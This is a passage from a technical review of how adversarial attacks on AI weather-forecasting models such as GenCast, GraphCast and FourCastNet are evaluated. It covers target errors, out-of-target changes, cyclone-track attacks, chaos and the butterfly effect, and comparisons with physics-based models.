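| Random noise | 2.22 | 69.03 | 37.62 | 61.70 |

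On ERA5 temperature, FABLE's error is almost five times ALA's, but both are small. The reported errors, unlike the closeness scores, appear to be true sums. Dividing them by 108 values and converting to kelvin gives an average miss of about 0.6 K for FABLE and about 0.1 K for ALA (this reference's own calculation). The model's ordinary forecasts are wrong by 1.84 K on average, so the difference would matter to few attackers.

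On the precipitation dataset, the six scores are within about 12% of one another, and random noise does slightly better than FABLE. On the other three datasets, random noise leaves between 6 and 60 times as much error as the best method.

### The missing row

A score of 63 is hard to interpret without the error for the unaltered input. Deng and colleagues' results table leaves out this error, whereas Liu and colleagues include it for traffic, and Heinrich and colleagues build the comparison into their score. It would have been easy to add, because the target is the original forecast plus the requested change, so the error with no attack is the total size of that change.

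The error with no attack is missing, and it affects how well the attacks appear to work. The table below shows how much of the distance to the precipitation target each method would have covered for three assumed values of that error (this reference's own calculation).

| Assumed error with no attack | TAAOWPF | Random noise | FABLE | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 1% | 1% | −1% |
| 100 | 37% | 31% | 31% | 29% |
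| 200 | 69% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The true value is probably near the top of the table, because random noise is not aimed at a target and so is unlikely to have covered 31% of the distance, let alone 65%. In that case, the best methods covered perhaps a tenth of the distance, and FABLE hardly moved the forecast towards its target.

For NLDAS temperature, another experiment by Deng and colleagues gives a rough substitute for the missing row. When they made FABLE's penalty on changes very strong, the average change to the input fell almost to zero and the in-target error rose to 2.05. The error with no attack is therefore probably about 2 or a little more. With its usual penalty, FABLE scored 0.39 in that experiment, so it removed around 80% of the error. Random noise scored 2.22, so it brought the forecast essentially no closer to the target (this reference's own inference).

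The precipitation targets may have been too high for the model to forecast. The 95th percentile is 0.44 kg/m², the 99th is 1.05 and the maximum is 10.19. If the targets were spread evenly between the 95th percentile and the maximum, about 94% of them would exceed the 99th percentile. The model also seems poor at forecasting rain. Its average error is 0.0807 kg/m², while a forecast of no rain anywhere would have an average error equal to the mean rainfall, which is 0.0832 over the whole dataset (this reference's own calculations). Such a model may rarely predict heavy rain, whatever the input.

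Deng and colleagues don't discuss whether the precipitation attacks reached their targets. They describe noise and FGSM as having the worst in-target error, but this isn't true of noise in the precipitation attacks. Testing targets at several percentiles, such as the 90th, 95th and 99th, would have shown where the attacks begin to fail.

### When the target is computed from the forecast

People often act on something derived from a forecast, such as a storm's track, rather than on the forecast fields. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* therefore uses a cyclone track as the target. The tracking program, TempestExtremes, finds low-pressure centres with a warm core and links them into a track if they meet criteria such as a minimum wind speed. A small change in the fields can determine whether a storm meets one of these criteria, so the error in the fields does not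 reliably show whether the track has moved.

The attacker's target track starts where the original does and covers the same distance at each step, but gradually turns in another direction. The evaluation covers ten major storms, with forecasts of nine and a half days. A point on the predicted track matches the target if it is within 2° (about 222 km) at the same time step, and the attack succeeds if at least half of the target's points match. A predicted track is a false alarm if it never meets a target track, or meets one only at the beginning.

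When Cyc-Attack, the paper's method, altered GraphCast's finished forecast, it had a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. When it altered GraphCast's input, the rates were 65% and 24%. Only altering the input attacks the forecasting model. Altering the finished forecast shows that fields GraphCast might never produce can mislead the tracking program. ALA, the comparison method, had detection rates of 22% on the forecast and 4% on the input.

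The detection rate is supposed to be the share of target tracks that the attack reproduced, but the printed figures don't fit that description. Cyc-Attack's two rates for the input attack correspond to 11 and 4 tracks out of 17, while ALA's correspond to 1 and 16 out of 25. Both methods had the same targets, so the totals should be equal. The rate seems instead to be the share of predicted tracks that match a target (this reference's own inference). If so, an attack that erases a storm without creating a new track doesn't lower the rate. Some tracks may also match without any attack, because when a forecast contains several storms, the attacker's target changes one track and keeps the others.

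For Hurricane Zeta (2020), success depended on how far the target was from the original track. The attack on the input failed for targets that were on average 755 km and 480 km away, and succeeded for targets that were on average 240 km and 180 km away. But the tolerance is 222 km, and the tracks start at the same point. If the distance between them grew steadily, about 62% of the original track's points would already be within tolerance of the nearest target, and 46% within tolerance of the next nearest (this reference's own calculation). The unaltered forecast might therefore have counted as a success for the nearest target and come close for the next.

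When the attacker's target for Zeta was no storm, the track disappeared from the forecast. This is the clearest result for Zeta, and judging it requires no tolerance. The track also disappeared when the target was 755 km away, but no new track formed there. The detection rule counts this second attack as a failure, but it would be enough for an attacker who wanted the people in the storm's path to be unprepared.

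## Should the forecast outside the target stay the same?

An attack that makes one city's forecast 10 °C warmer may also warm the rest of the country. In-target faithfulness ignores this, so Deng and colleagues measure it separately as the out-target absolute error:

Out-AE = sum of |attacked forecast − adversarial target| over all other places and times.

Outside the target, the attacker wants the forecast to stay the same, so the out-target error is the total change to values that the attacker wanted to keep. An attack that does nothing has an out-target error of zero, so a low error counts in an attack's favour only if the attack also reaches its target.

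### Why stray changes matter

Each extra region where the forecast changes gives someone else a chance to notice the attack. Arif and colleagues point out that a trial run could also expose it if the forecast doesn't match the actual weather. Changes outside the target also make the attack less precise. An attacker who wants farmers in Iowa to delay planting gains nothing from a false forecast of rain in Florida, which might even move markets in the wrong direction.

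The FGSM baseline shows that a low in-target error can accompany large changes elsewhere in the forecast. On the NLDAS temperature data, FGSM appears to remove more than half of the in-target error, but its out-target error is 1,496, compared with 1.3 for FABLE. That averages 0.095 standard deviations for each of the 15,828 values outside the target (this reference's own calculation). FGSM therefore changes the forecast across the whole continent by nearly as much as it changes the input, which is 0.1.

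For tropical cyclones, *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* measures stray changes by counting false cyclones, because having them scattered across the map makes an attack easier to detect. When the attacks altered finished forecasts of ten major storms, three gradient-based baselines had false-alarm rates between 59% and 88%, compared with 8% for Cyc-Attack. The worst baseline's detection and false-alarm rates fit 3 and 125 tracks out of 142, respectively (this reference's own inference), which would mean more than a hundred false cyclones. Cyc-Attack avoids this largely by making smaller changes to the fields farther from the storm's original and target tracks. Without this distance weighting, its false-alarm rate rose to 89%.

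### Adding up thousands of small changes

The table compares FABLE's out-target error with that of four other methods, in standardised units.

| Method | NLDAS temperature | NLDAS precipitation | ERA5 temperature | ERA5 sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 1.3 | 61 | 21.6 | 34 |
| ALA | 2.4 | 147 | 14.5 | 40 |
| STPGD | 8.1 | 128 | 52.4 | 72 |
| TAAOWPF | 9.7 | 144 | 36.6 | 85 |
| Random noise | 288 | 5,143 | 6,237 | 13,700 |

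On ERA5 temperature, ALA's out-AE is a third lower than FABLE's, although Deng and colleagues write that FABLE "consistently maintains smaller out-AE" than the gradient-based methods. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a run one standard deviation (2.8 across the five runs) worse than ALA's average would still beat FABLE. ALA also came closer to the target on this dataset, so it did better on both parts of faithfulness.

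FABLE's lead on precipitation is large but hard to interpret. Its in-target error there was no better than random noise's, so its out-target error may be low partly because FABLE changed the forecast very little.

These sums cover far more values than the in-target error does. An ERA5 forecast has 24,468 values outside the target and 108 inside it. FABLE's total error on ERA5 temperature is seven times larger outside the target than inside it, but its average error per value is about 32 times smaller. Outside the target, FABLE changes the forecast by an average of 0.019 K and ALA by 0.012 K (this reference's own calculations). Both changes are far smaller than the model's ordinary error of 1.84 K, so neither would be noticeable if it were spread evenly.

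But the sum does not show whether the change is spread evenly. FABLE's 21.6 standard deviations add up to about 454 K, which could be 0.019 K everywhere, or 10 K in each of 45 values and nothing elsewhere. The second case would put a false heat wave in nearly four other grid cells for the whole three-day forecast (this reference's own calculation). Reporting the largest change outside the target, or the number of values that change by more than 1 K, would distinguish the two cases.

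A smaller change to the input doesn't guarantee a smaller out-target error either. When Deng and colleagues made FABLE's penalty on input changes very strong, the changes almost vanished, but the out-target error rose from 1.4 to 4.3. This may be because the penalty leaves out the smoothest component of the input. A strong penalty may therefore push the attack towards faint, broad changes, which affect the forecast over a wide area.

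### What a real change does to its surroundings

A forecast that scores perfectly on both parts of faithfulness can look very odd on a weather map. For NLDAS temperature, the target shifts a single grid cell, about 110 km from north to south, by up to 10 K and requires the adjoining cells to stay the same. But wind carries heat and moisture from place to place, so if the temperature in one city changes, the temperatures around it should normally change too, as should the earlier weather upwind.

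AI weather models have learned at least some of this behaviour. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added local disturbances to a steady, average atmosphere and ran Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on ERA5. The effects spread outwards from each disturbance. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the model's training prevents that.

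One experiment started with a region of low pressure at upper levels east of Japan. After two days, the low had moved to the central Pacific, and new circulations had appeared on both sides. By the fourth day, the disturbance had spread into a train of waves that reached western North America, roughly 7,000 km away, which is a speed of 20 metres per second (this reference's own estimate). In another experiment, the air over part of the tropics was heated by only 0.1 K a day. The effect was small and mostly nearby after five days, but by day 20 it had changed the height of the 500 hPa level outside the tropics by more than 100 m in places.

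Hakim and Masanam compared these results with theory and earlier research but didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the agreement is mainly qualitative. Still, the results suggest that a realistic local change affects nearby areas first and distant ones later. The out-target error can be zero only if the change never affects either.

In their attack on the forecast for South America, Arif and colleagues count it as a success that the differences stay within the region, but the temperatures there don't match the target. They suggest that "spatial mixing" within the model dilutes local changes over time. If so, the mixing should also have carried some of the change out of the region, though perhaps too little to show on their map.

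The test also isn't very demanding, because the region is so large, covering 50 degrees of longitude and 75 degrees of latitude. A disturbance moving at 20 metres per second travels about 1,700 km in a day, so if the forecast was for 24 hours ahead, as in their first demonstration, most of the change would still have been inside the region (this reference's own calculation).

### Rain that moves and rain that vanishes

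Ueyama and colleagues perturb the data to reduce extreme rain in a target region. In the cases they map, their guided method lowers rainfall in the target and raises it in neighbouring areas, which they consider physically reasonable. The attack of Imgrund and colleagues removes almost all the rain in the target but hardly changes the neighbouring areas, most clearly in India and Mozambique. Ueyama and colleagues call this result unrealistic.

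Rain that vanishes from a forecast is suspicious, but it does not necessarily violate conservation of water, because the moisture could stay in the air and fall later or somewhere else. GenCast forecasts humidity as well as rain, so an evaluator could check whether the missing water appears elsewhere in the forecast.

The averages over all 219 events seem at first to contradict the maps. The success rate in the table is the share of grid points with extreme rain in the normal forecast where rainfall falls below the threshold after the intervention. The last two columns measure how much the rainfall forecast changes outside the target region, as root-mean-square error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE).

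| Method | Rain removed | Success rate | RMSE outside (×10⁻⁴) | MAE outside (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of Imgrund and colleagues | 94.9% | 100% | 15.95 | 435.0 |
| Guided, scale 1,000 | 31.4% | 78.2% | 0.94 | 2.97 |
| Guided, scale 2,500 | 54.1% | 94.2% | 1.77 | 4.95 |
| Guided, scale 5,000 | 72.0% | 99.7% | 2.60 | 8.15 |
| Guided, scale 7,500 | 80.3% | 100% | 3.10 | 8.45 |
| Guided, scale 10,000 | 84.8% | 100% | 3.45 | 10.45 |

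At a guidance scale of 7,500, both methods succeed fully, but outside the target the attack's RMSE is five times larger than the guided method's, and its MAE is more than fifty times larger. On the maps, however, the guided method is the one that changed the surroundings.

Both results can be true because the maps show only the neighbourhood of each target, while the errors cover the whole globe. The two error measures also react differently to how widespread a change is. If a change of size a affects a share p of the grid points, then

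MAE = p × a and RMSE = √p × a, so p = (MAE / RMSE)².

For the attack, this gives a change of about 6 mm at 7% of the grid points, or roughly 4,800 points. For the guided method at scale 7,500, it gives about 11 mm at 0.07% of them, or roughly 50 points. A target region contains 25 points and a ring two points wide around it contains 56, so 50 points is about what one would expect if the rain had moved from the target into that ring. These are this reference's own calculations, which assume that the errors are in metres. They are rough because real changes vary in size.

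The attack's effect on distant places is unsurprising, since its budget allows changes to temperature and wind all over the planet. But some of the error there could come from GenCast's random starting noise. The guided runs must have shared that noise with the normal forecast, or far more than 50 points would have changed. Ueyama and colleagues don't say whether the attack's runs did. When they applied the same perturbations to GraphCast, which has no such randomness, the RMSE outside the target was almost identical, at 1.862 for the attack and 1.860 for the guided method at scale 7,500. The large gap therefore seems to be specific to GenCast, whether it comes from the noise or from the way GenCast responds to the attack.

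An ordinary error measure also counts a displaced storm twice, once where the rain has disappeared and again where it has arrived, which meteorologists call the double penalty. To allow for this, Ueyama and colleagues add the Fractions Skill Score, which compares the share of grid points with extreme rain in small neighbourhoods. A score of 1 means the two forecasts agree. The guided method scores at least 0.96 for neighbourhoods of one, three and five degrees, while the attack scores 0.47, 0.55 and 0.58. Small shifts in storm position can't explain why the attack's scores stay so low in the larger neighbourhoods, though different noise might.

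When Ueyama and colleagues discuss the maps, they treat extra rain next to the target as evidence that the intervention is plausible. But in the table, the same rain increases the error outside the target, which they describe as degradation.

### A cyclone, a heat wave and a hurricane

Imgrund and colleagues faced a similar choice when they hid real events. They altered the weather state two and a half days before each event's peak, but didn't calculate an out-target error.

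In the attacked forecast for Cyclone Amphan, the storm drops its rain over the ocean and dies out, which the paper calls a "plausible dissipation". Much of that plausibility comes from changes outside the target region, which the attacker didn't request. If the rain over the ocean had stayed as it was in the original forecast, a fully developed cyclone would have approached the coast and then disappeared at the edge of the target rectangle.

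For the 2006 European heat wave, they targeted only the eastern part, but the extreme temperatures also disappeared from adjacent areas. They describe this spillover as plausible because it removes the whole event, but consider the low temperatures around the North Sea in the same forecast unnatural. An out-target error couldn't distinguish between the two because it would count every degree of cooling outside the target equally. Comparing the forecast with past summers would help, since the North Sea coast often has no heat wave in summer but is rarely as cold as 5 °C.

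For Hurricane Katrina, the target was only the wind speed at two places, lower at the original landfall site near New Orleans and higher at another site, but the storm's entire path moved. A strict out-target error would penalise nearly all of this change, even though a hurricane has to take a different path to make landfall somewhere else.

### Which forecast should be the comparison?

An evaluator could compare the forecast outside the target with what usually accompanies the change at the target. Hakim and Masanam built some of their disturbances this way, using past weather data to calculate how every variable at every location tends to vary with the pressure at a single point. The same calculation could give an expected forecast around an attacker's target.

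In a made-up example, temperatures in two neighbouring cells each have a standard deviation of 5 K, and their correlation is 0.9. If an attack warms the first cell by 9.5 K, the second should be about 8.6 K warmer on average, with a typical scatter of 2.2 K. A forecast that leaves the second cell unchanged has an out-target error of zero, but that cell's temperature is nearly four times that scatter below the expected value (this reference's own calculation). Such averages are less reliable for rare events, which are often what the attacker wants to fabricate.

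When the target event is uncertain even without an attack, GenCast itself could supply the comparison. An evaluator could run it many times on the unaltered input and keep the runs in which the event happens by chance. If the event is a hurricane landfall at the attacker's chosen site, these runs would show how pressure, rain and wind elsewhere differ when the storm takes that path. The attacked forecast should resemble these runs more than it resembles the original forecast. This comparison tests consistency only with the atmosphere as GenCast models it, and it requires at least a few runs that contain the event.

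The original forecast is still the right comparison for places the change could not have reached. At 20 metres per second, a disturbance travels about 860 km in 12 hours and 3,500 km in two days (this reference's own calculation). An evaluator could expect a coherent response within that distance and almost no change beyond it. The same distance limit would have to apply to earlier hours, because a different temperature over London on Wednesday may require different weather over the Atlantic on Tuesday.

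A coherent forecast isn't always stealthier. It differs from the original in more places, so it contradicts other centres' forecasts over a wider area. Observations can also contradict it sooner. In the attacked forecast for Amphan, the storm weakens over the ocean while the real storm was intensifying, so satellite images would have shown the mismatch before landfall. A forecast altered only at the coast would have looked stranger when issued, but its predictions for the open ocean would have kept coming true.

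## Is the changed forecast a mistake or a correct response?

In an image attack, the photograph still shows a cat after the attacker has altered some pixels, so any other label is a mistake. A changed forecast, however, may be the correct response to the altered data. If a road sensor reads 25 miles per hour instead of 65, a good traffic model should predict congestion nearby, because a real drop to 25 would usually mean congestion. The problem is harder for weather because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two nearly identical states can lead to very different weather, so even a tiny change to the input can change the correct forecast.

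Tampering with data doesn't change the weather, so a forecast made from the altered data can be false. Imgrund and colleagues mean this by "false extreme events". But the model made a mistake only if the real atmosphere, starting from the altered state, would have developed differently from the forecast.

Whether the changed forecast is a mistake affects what forecasters should do. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. That makes sense if GenCast overreacts to changes that would barely affect a traditional physics-based model. If both kinds of model would respond in the same way, keeping the physics-based model gives no protection, and forecasters should focus on securing the observations.

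### A chaotic system in one line

The table shows two sequences whose starting values, both between 0 and 1, differ by a thousandth. In each sequence, the number after x is 4x(1 − x). The calculation is this reference's own.

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

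The gap doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately buys only about ten more steps.

Suppose the true value is 0.300 and an attacker changes the reading to 0.301. A model that applies the rule exactly forecasts 0.620 for step ten. The true value at that step will be 0.043, so the forecast is badly wrong, but the model computed it correctly from the reading it received. A second model forecasts 0.043 for both readings, so it would be wrong by 0.577 if the true starting value were 0.301. A third model forecasts 0.900 from the altered reading, which is wrong for either starting value. A robustness test that measures only how far the forecast moves would pass the second model and fail the other two.

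### The search for the fastest-growing change

Meteorologists were looking for small changes with large effects years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images. One result of that search is the singular vector. For a short forecast and a small enough perturbation δ, the change in the forecast is roughly Mδ, where M is a matrix. The leading singular vector is the δ that makes

‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖

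as large as possible. ECMWF uses singular vectors to create the slightly different starting states for its ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. Researchers also use them to decide where extra observations would help most, as they did for Typhoon Jangmi in 2008.

The matrix is only an approximation, and it gets worse for longer forecasts and larger perturbations. In 2003, Mu, Duan and colleagues therefore proposed the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), which uses the full forecasting model g:

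maximise ‖g(X + δ) − g(X)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is an untargeted attack by Deng and colleagues' definition. Imgrund and colleagues' attack has a different goal and budget, but both methods search for a small change to the starting state that has a large effect on a chosen part of the forecast.

Meteorologists take a large change in the forecast as a sign of where the atmosphere is unstable and where better observations would help, while security researchers take it as evidence that the model is vulnerable. The meteorologists' interpretation assumes that the model responds as the atmosphere does, which is easier to defend for a model built on physical equations than for a neural network.

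Random noise is also a poor comparison because little of it lies in the directions where perturbations grow fast. Suppose a system has 1,000 independent directions of change, and changes in one direction grow tenfold while changes in all the others halve. A perturbation of size 1 in the growing direction reaches size 10, while a random perturbation of size 1 typically shrinks to about 0.6 (this reference's own calculation). This difference can arise without any fault in the system. Arif and colleagues find that designed changes affect FourCastNet far more than noise does, but the real atmosphere might show the same contrast.

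### Adding noise to Hurricane Florence

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) measured how random noise affects FourCastNetv2, the successor to FourCastNet. They started from the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018 and added independent noise to every variable at every grid point. The noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation. At each level, they ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours and compared the hurricane's predicted track with the real one.

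The predicted track stayed accurate with up to 10% noise and was worse at 20% and above. Even at 50%, the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model predicted too weak a storm at every noise level, including zero, so noise can't be the main cause of that error.

For temperature, 10% noise means about 2 K at each grid point, based on the standard deviation of Deng and colleagues' ERA5 data. That is about thirty times the typical change under Imgrund and colleagues' budget in the earlier example, which assumed a background error of 1 K (this reference's own calculation). FourCastNetv2 can therefore tolerate large random changes, but this is little evidence of how it responds to small designed ones. A steady track also doesn't show that the model responded correctly, because Lizerbram and colleagues didn't run a physics-based model on the same noisy states. The real atmosphere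 might also smooth out abrupt temperature differences between neighboring grid points.

When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a nonzero average, the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. They suspect that the shifted inputs no longer matched the averages the model uses to standardise its data. However, even the smallest shift was large, at 2% of a variable's mean. That is nearly 6 K for surface temperature and about 20 hPa for sea-level pressure, across the whole globe (this reference's own calculation). Imgrund and colleagues require their perturbations to have a mean of zero, so their attack can't exploit this weakness.

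Lizerbram and colleagues also gave the model completely random fields. Within 84 hours, it turned them into smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure, although surface pressure stayed mostly random and some humidity values were below zero. The smooth maps show that FourCastNetv2 can produce plausible-looking weather that hardly depends on its input. They don't count as a success, because no correct forecast exists for a state that can't occur.

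### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models can also respond too weakly. Selz and Craig (2023) provided the first clear evidence in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* by running several forecasts from almost identical starting states. The differences between forecasts grew only slowly in the AI model Pangu-Weather, whereas in physics-based models they grow very quickly at first.

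In the atmosphere, tiny differences first grow in thunderstorms and other rising, condensing air. They then spread to larger weather systems, and after about two weeks they affect the whole planet. The smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows, so each improvement in the data extends the forecast by less, until better data no longer extend it. In the one-line system above, a smaller difference still doubles at the same average rate, so every improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by more steps.

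Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the experiment with six AI models, including GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNetv2. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the physics-based model ICON, with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. By this reference's own calculation, the differences in wind speed therefore grew about 300-fold, enough to turn a thousandth of the usual uncertainty into nearly a third of it.

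None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. In some, differences grew only slowly. In others, including GenCast, they grew faster at first, but this growth came from numerical noise spread fairly evenly over the map rather than from areas of rain. For FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, the fast growth disappeared when the models ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in all the AI models and in ICON.

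GenCast's realism seems to depend on scale. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 GenCast forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The spread among the GenCast forecasts grew at a realistic rate at scales of about 4,000 km and more. But the forecasts differed because of the model's internal random noise, not altered input, so this is only indirect evidence of how GenCast responds to a perturbation.

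The attack of Imgrund and colleagues seems to use perturbations of about the size at which physics-based and AI models begin to respond differently. In ICON, the growth rate stays roughly constant as the initial differences shrink to about 10% of the usual uncertainty, then rises as they shrink further. The attack's full budget is about 7% of the background error, and fabricating an extreme of wind or heat takes about 4% on average. The comparison is this reference's own, and the two measures of uncertainty aren't identical.

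Selz and Craig trace the problem to the training data. Each analysis differs from the true atmosphere by the full analysis uncertainty, so a model can't learn from the data how two states that differ by a thousandth of that amount would diverge. They conclude that a perfectly trained deterministic model should give similar forecasts for slightly different inputs. A large change in the forecast after a tiny change in the input therefore looks suspicious, since the model can't have learned it from examples of that size. The response could still be correct if the model learned it from larger changes of the same shape and scaled it down.

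Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest instead that the butterfly effect is missing because training data leave out small, fast processes. The effect was missing even in AI models trained on simulations that involved no data assimilation, so errors in the analysis can't be the whole cause. They also found that more realistic sensitivity can make forecasts worse. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step, which lacks the fast growth of small differences, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a one-hour time step showed growth much closer to ICON's, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A forecasting centre may therefore prefer a model that responds to small changes less than the atmosphere would.

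### Are the model's sensitivities physical?

A white-box attacker starts from the gradient, which measures how a small change to each input value affects the forecast. Meteorologists calculate the same quantity for physics-based models with a program called an adjoint, so the two gradients can be compared directly.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for Xynthia, a 2010 storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe. They used the neural network design behind FourCastNetv2 and calculated how each starting value affected wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. An earlier study had done the same with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. The maps from the two studies looked very similar. In both, the storm depended most on moisture in a narrow band within a long plume of humid air, and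 the sensitivity to wind had the same S shape west of Portugal.

The gradient also implied that changes high in the atmosphere would strengthen the winds near the surface, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical principle that would explain this. The model relied heavily on geopotential, and its surface pressure responded less than in the physics-based study. The researchers judged the similarity between the two studies by eye because the models use different variables, grids and starting data.

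A model with a mostly physical gradient can still be quite vulnerable to attack, because an optimiser selects whatever has the largest effect, including any false connection the model has learned. In the altitude test by Ueyama and colleagues, the attack of Imgrund and colleagues made its largest changes at upper levels, where Baño-Medina and colleagues found the unexplained sensitivity. This may be a coincidence, since the attack was on GenCast and the sensitivity was found in a different model.

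The size of the response is suspicious too. Baño-Medina and colleagues used the gradient to build a perturbation in line with ordinary errors in the starting state, about 1 K and 1 metre per second at most. It changed the wind energy by up to 70 m²/s², enough to raise a wind of 20 metres per second to about 23 (this reference's own conversion). Imgrund and colleagues raised winds by around 30 metres per second in two days, probably with smaller changes to the starting state at most grid points. Their attack used 50 optimisation steps and could alter the whole globe, so it should have a larger effect, but a tenfold difference is a lot for that to explain.

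AI models also respond so differently to the same data that they can't all be responding as the atmosphere would. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran four models for 30 days, then inserted ERA5 temperatures to see how well the winds and other variables would adjust. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, two models with broad pretraining, responded most strongly and GraphCast most weakly.

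### Running the altered state through a physics-based model

The most direct test would give the same altered state to an AI model g and a physics-based model P, then compare

g(X + δ) − g(X) with P(X + δ) − P(X).

Each model's response is its forecast from the altered state minus its forecast from the unaltered state. This subtraction removes the ordinary differences between the models. If the two responses are similar, the changed forecast is probably a correct response to false data. If the storm appears only in the AI forecast, the AI model has probably made a mistake.

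Ueyama and colleagues leave this test for future work, partly because, they argue, an unbalanced perturbation may soon die away in a physics-based model. Such decay could mean that GenCast was wrong to let the perturbation grow, or that converting the altered state to the physics-based model's different grid and variables introduced a new imbalance. Decay also wouldn't show whether a balanced version of the same attack would work.

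An evaluator could separate these possibilities with a few extra tests. They could add a balanced perturbation of the same size that should grow, to check that the conversion isn't suppressing growth. They could also split the attack's perturbation into balanced and unbalanced parts and give each to both models. If GenCast responded mostly to the unbalanced part while the physics-based model quickly shed it, that would be good evidence of a flaw in GenCast. Each test would need several runs, because random growth in thunderstorms can matter when perturbations are this small.

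No one appears to have done this for a perturbation designed as an attack. The closest experiment is in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, by Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), who don't describe their perturbations as adversarial. They used the gradients of FuXi, an AI weather model, to calculate CNOPs for 12 typhoons, aiming to change the forecast around each storm as much as possible after five days. They then added the same perturbations to the starting state of WRF, a widely used physics-based model.

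The perturbations grew in both FuXi and WRF. After five days, they had moved Typhoon Chanthu's predicted track by more than 1,400 km in each model, with similar patterns of change. The CNOP had a slightly smaller effect in WRF than in FuXi, but its effect in WRF was still larger than that of random noise, a mixture of noise and CNOP, or the errors of an earlier FuXi forecast. Pu and colleagues didn't search for the most effective perturbation in WRF itself, so these results show only that the CNOP had a larger effect than the three alternatives, which doesn't justify their conclusion that it is physically optimal.

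This is still good evidence that an optimiser working on an AI model can find a real instability of the atmosphere, at least as WRF represents it. It also weakens the objection about balance. Pu and colleagues changed temperature and wind but not surface pressure or the heights of pressure levels, so nothing forced their perturbations to be balanced. The perturbations grew in WRF anyway.

The experiment is hard to apply to attacks, partly because of how it filtered the gradient. At each step of the search, Pu and colleagues removed all detail finer than about 200 km from the gradient, because models don't represent such small scales reliably. The published attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet have no equivalent filter, and changes that affect only the AI model are likely to be in the fine detail.

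The perturbations were also much larger. Pu and colleagues limited their energy to 0.4 m²/s² to match the estimated error of an analysis. This is equivalent to changing the temperature by about 0.5 K or the wind by 0.9 metres per second throughout the region (this reference's own calculation). Even the smallest limit they tried, 0.05 m²/s², corresponds to about 35% of the analysis error in amplitude, compared with at most 7% of the background error for Imgrund and colleagues. The effect fell quickly as the perturbations got smaller, and halving their amplitude reduced the shift in Chanthu's track to less than 400 km. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with the perturbation that moved Hurricane Katrina in GenCast's forecast, with and without its fine detail.

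If the two models disagreed, an evaluator would still have to decide which to trust. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one, since physics-based models have known shortcomings and AI models may forecast the weather in a different way. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on how small differences grow. The evidence supports this view, because the physics-based model ICON behaved in broadly the same way at four resolutions, while the AI models contradicted one another and some behaved differently on different types of processor. Using two independent physics-based models would make the judgment more reliable, especially for heavy rain, which is also difficult to forecast with such models.

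## How should attacks be compared when the criteria conflict?

One attack rarely beats another on every measure. On the ERA5 temperature data, ALA came nearer to its target than FABLE did, but FABLE changed the input less. Which attack is better depends on how an evaluator combines the scores. Deng and colleagues varied the settings of FABLE and the other attacks, and their results show how much of one quality an attacker must give up to gain another.

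### A larger budget

The attacks ALA, TAAOWPF and STPGD brought precipitation forecasts closer to their targets as the perturbation budget grew. They also changed the forecasts more outside the target and moved the altered inputs further from the originals.

The gain at the target is expected, since a larger budget still permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. The growing error elsewhere is harder to explain, because the attacks are designed to leave those values unchanged. It may arise because FABLE's objective squares the forecast errors, as the adapted baselines may also do, while the reported scores add up absolute errors. Replacing one error of 10 with a thousand errors of 0.1 lowers the sum of squares from 100 to 10 but raises the sum of absolute errors from 10 to 100 (this reference's own example). An attack can therefore improve on its own objective while spreading small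 errors across the map.

The comparison of budgets may also reflect differences in step size, because Deng and colleagues set each attack's step size in proportion to its budget. If they did so throughout, the attacks with larger budgets also took larger steps, which alone could leave larger changes in the input.

### A stronger penalty

Deng and colleagues varied FABLE's penalty on changes to the input's wavelet components, using the NLDAS temperature data. Lower is better in every column after the first.

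| Penalty | In-target error | Out-target error | Closeness | Spatial change | Temporal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3786 | 1.3597 | 0.0301 | 0.1457 | 0.0495 |
| 0.000001 | 0.3934 | 1.3561 | 0.0135 | 0.0639 | 0.0260 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4591 | 1.1682 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5749 | 1.4388 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 2.0501 | 4.2867 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

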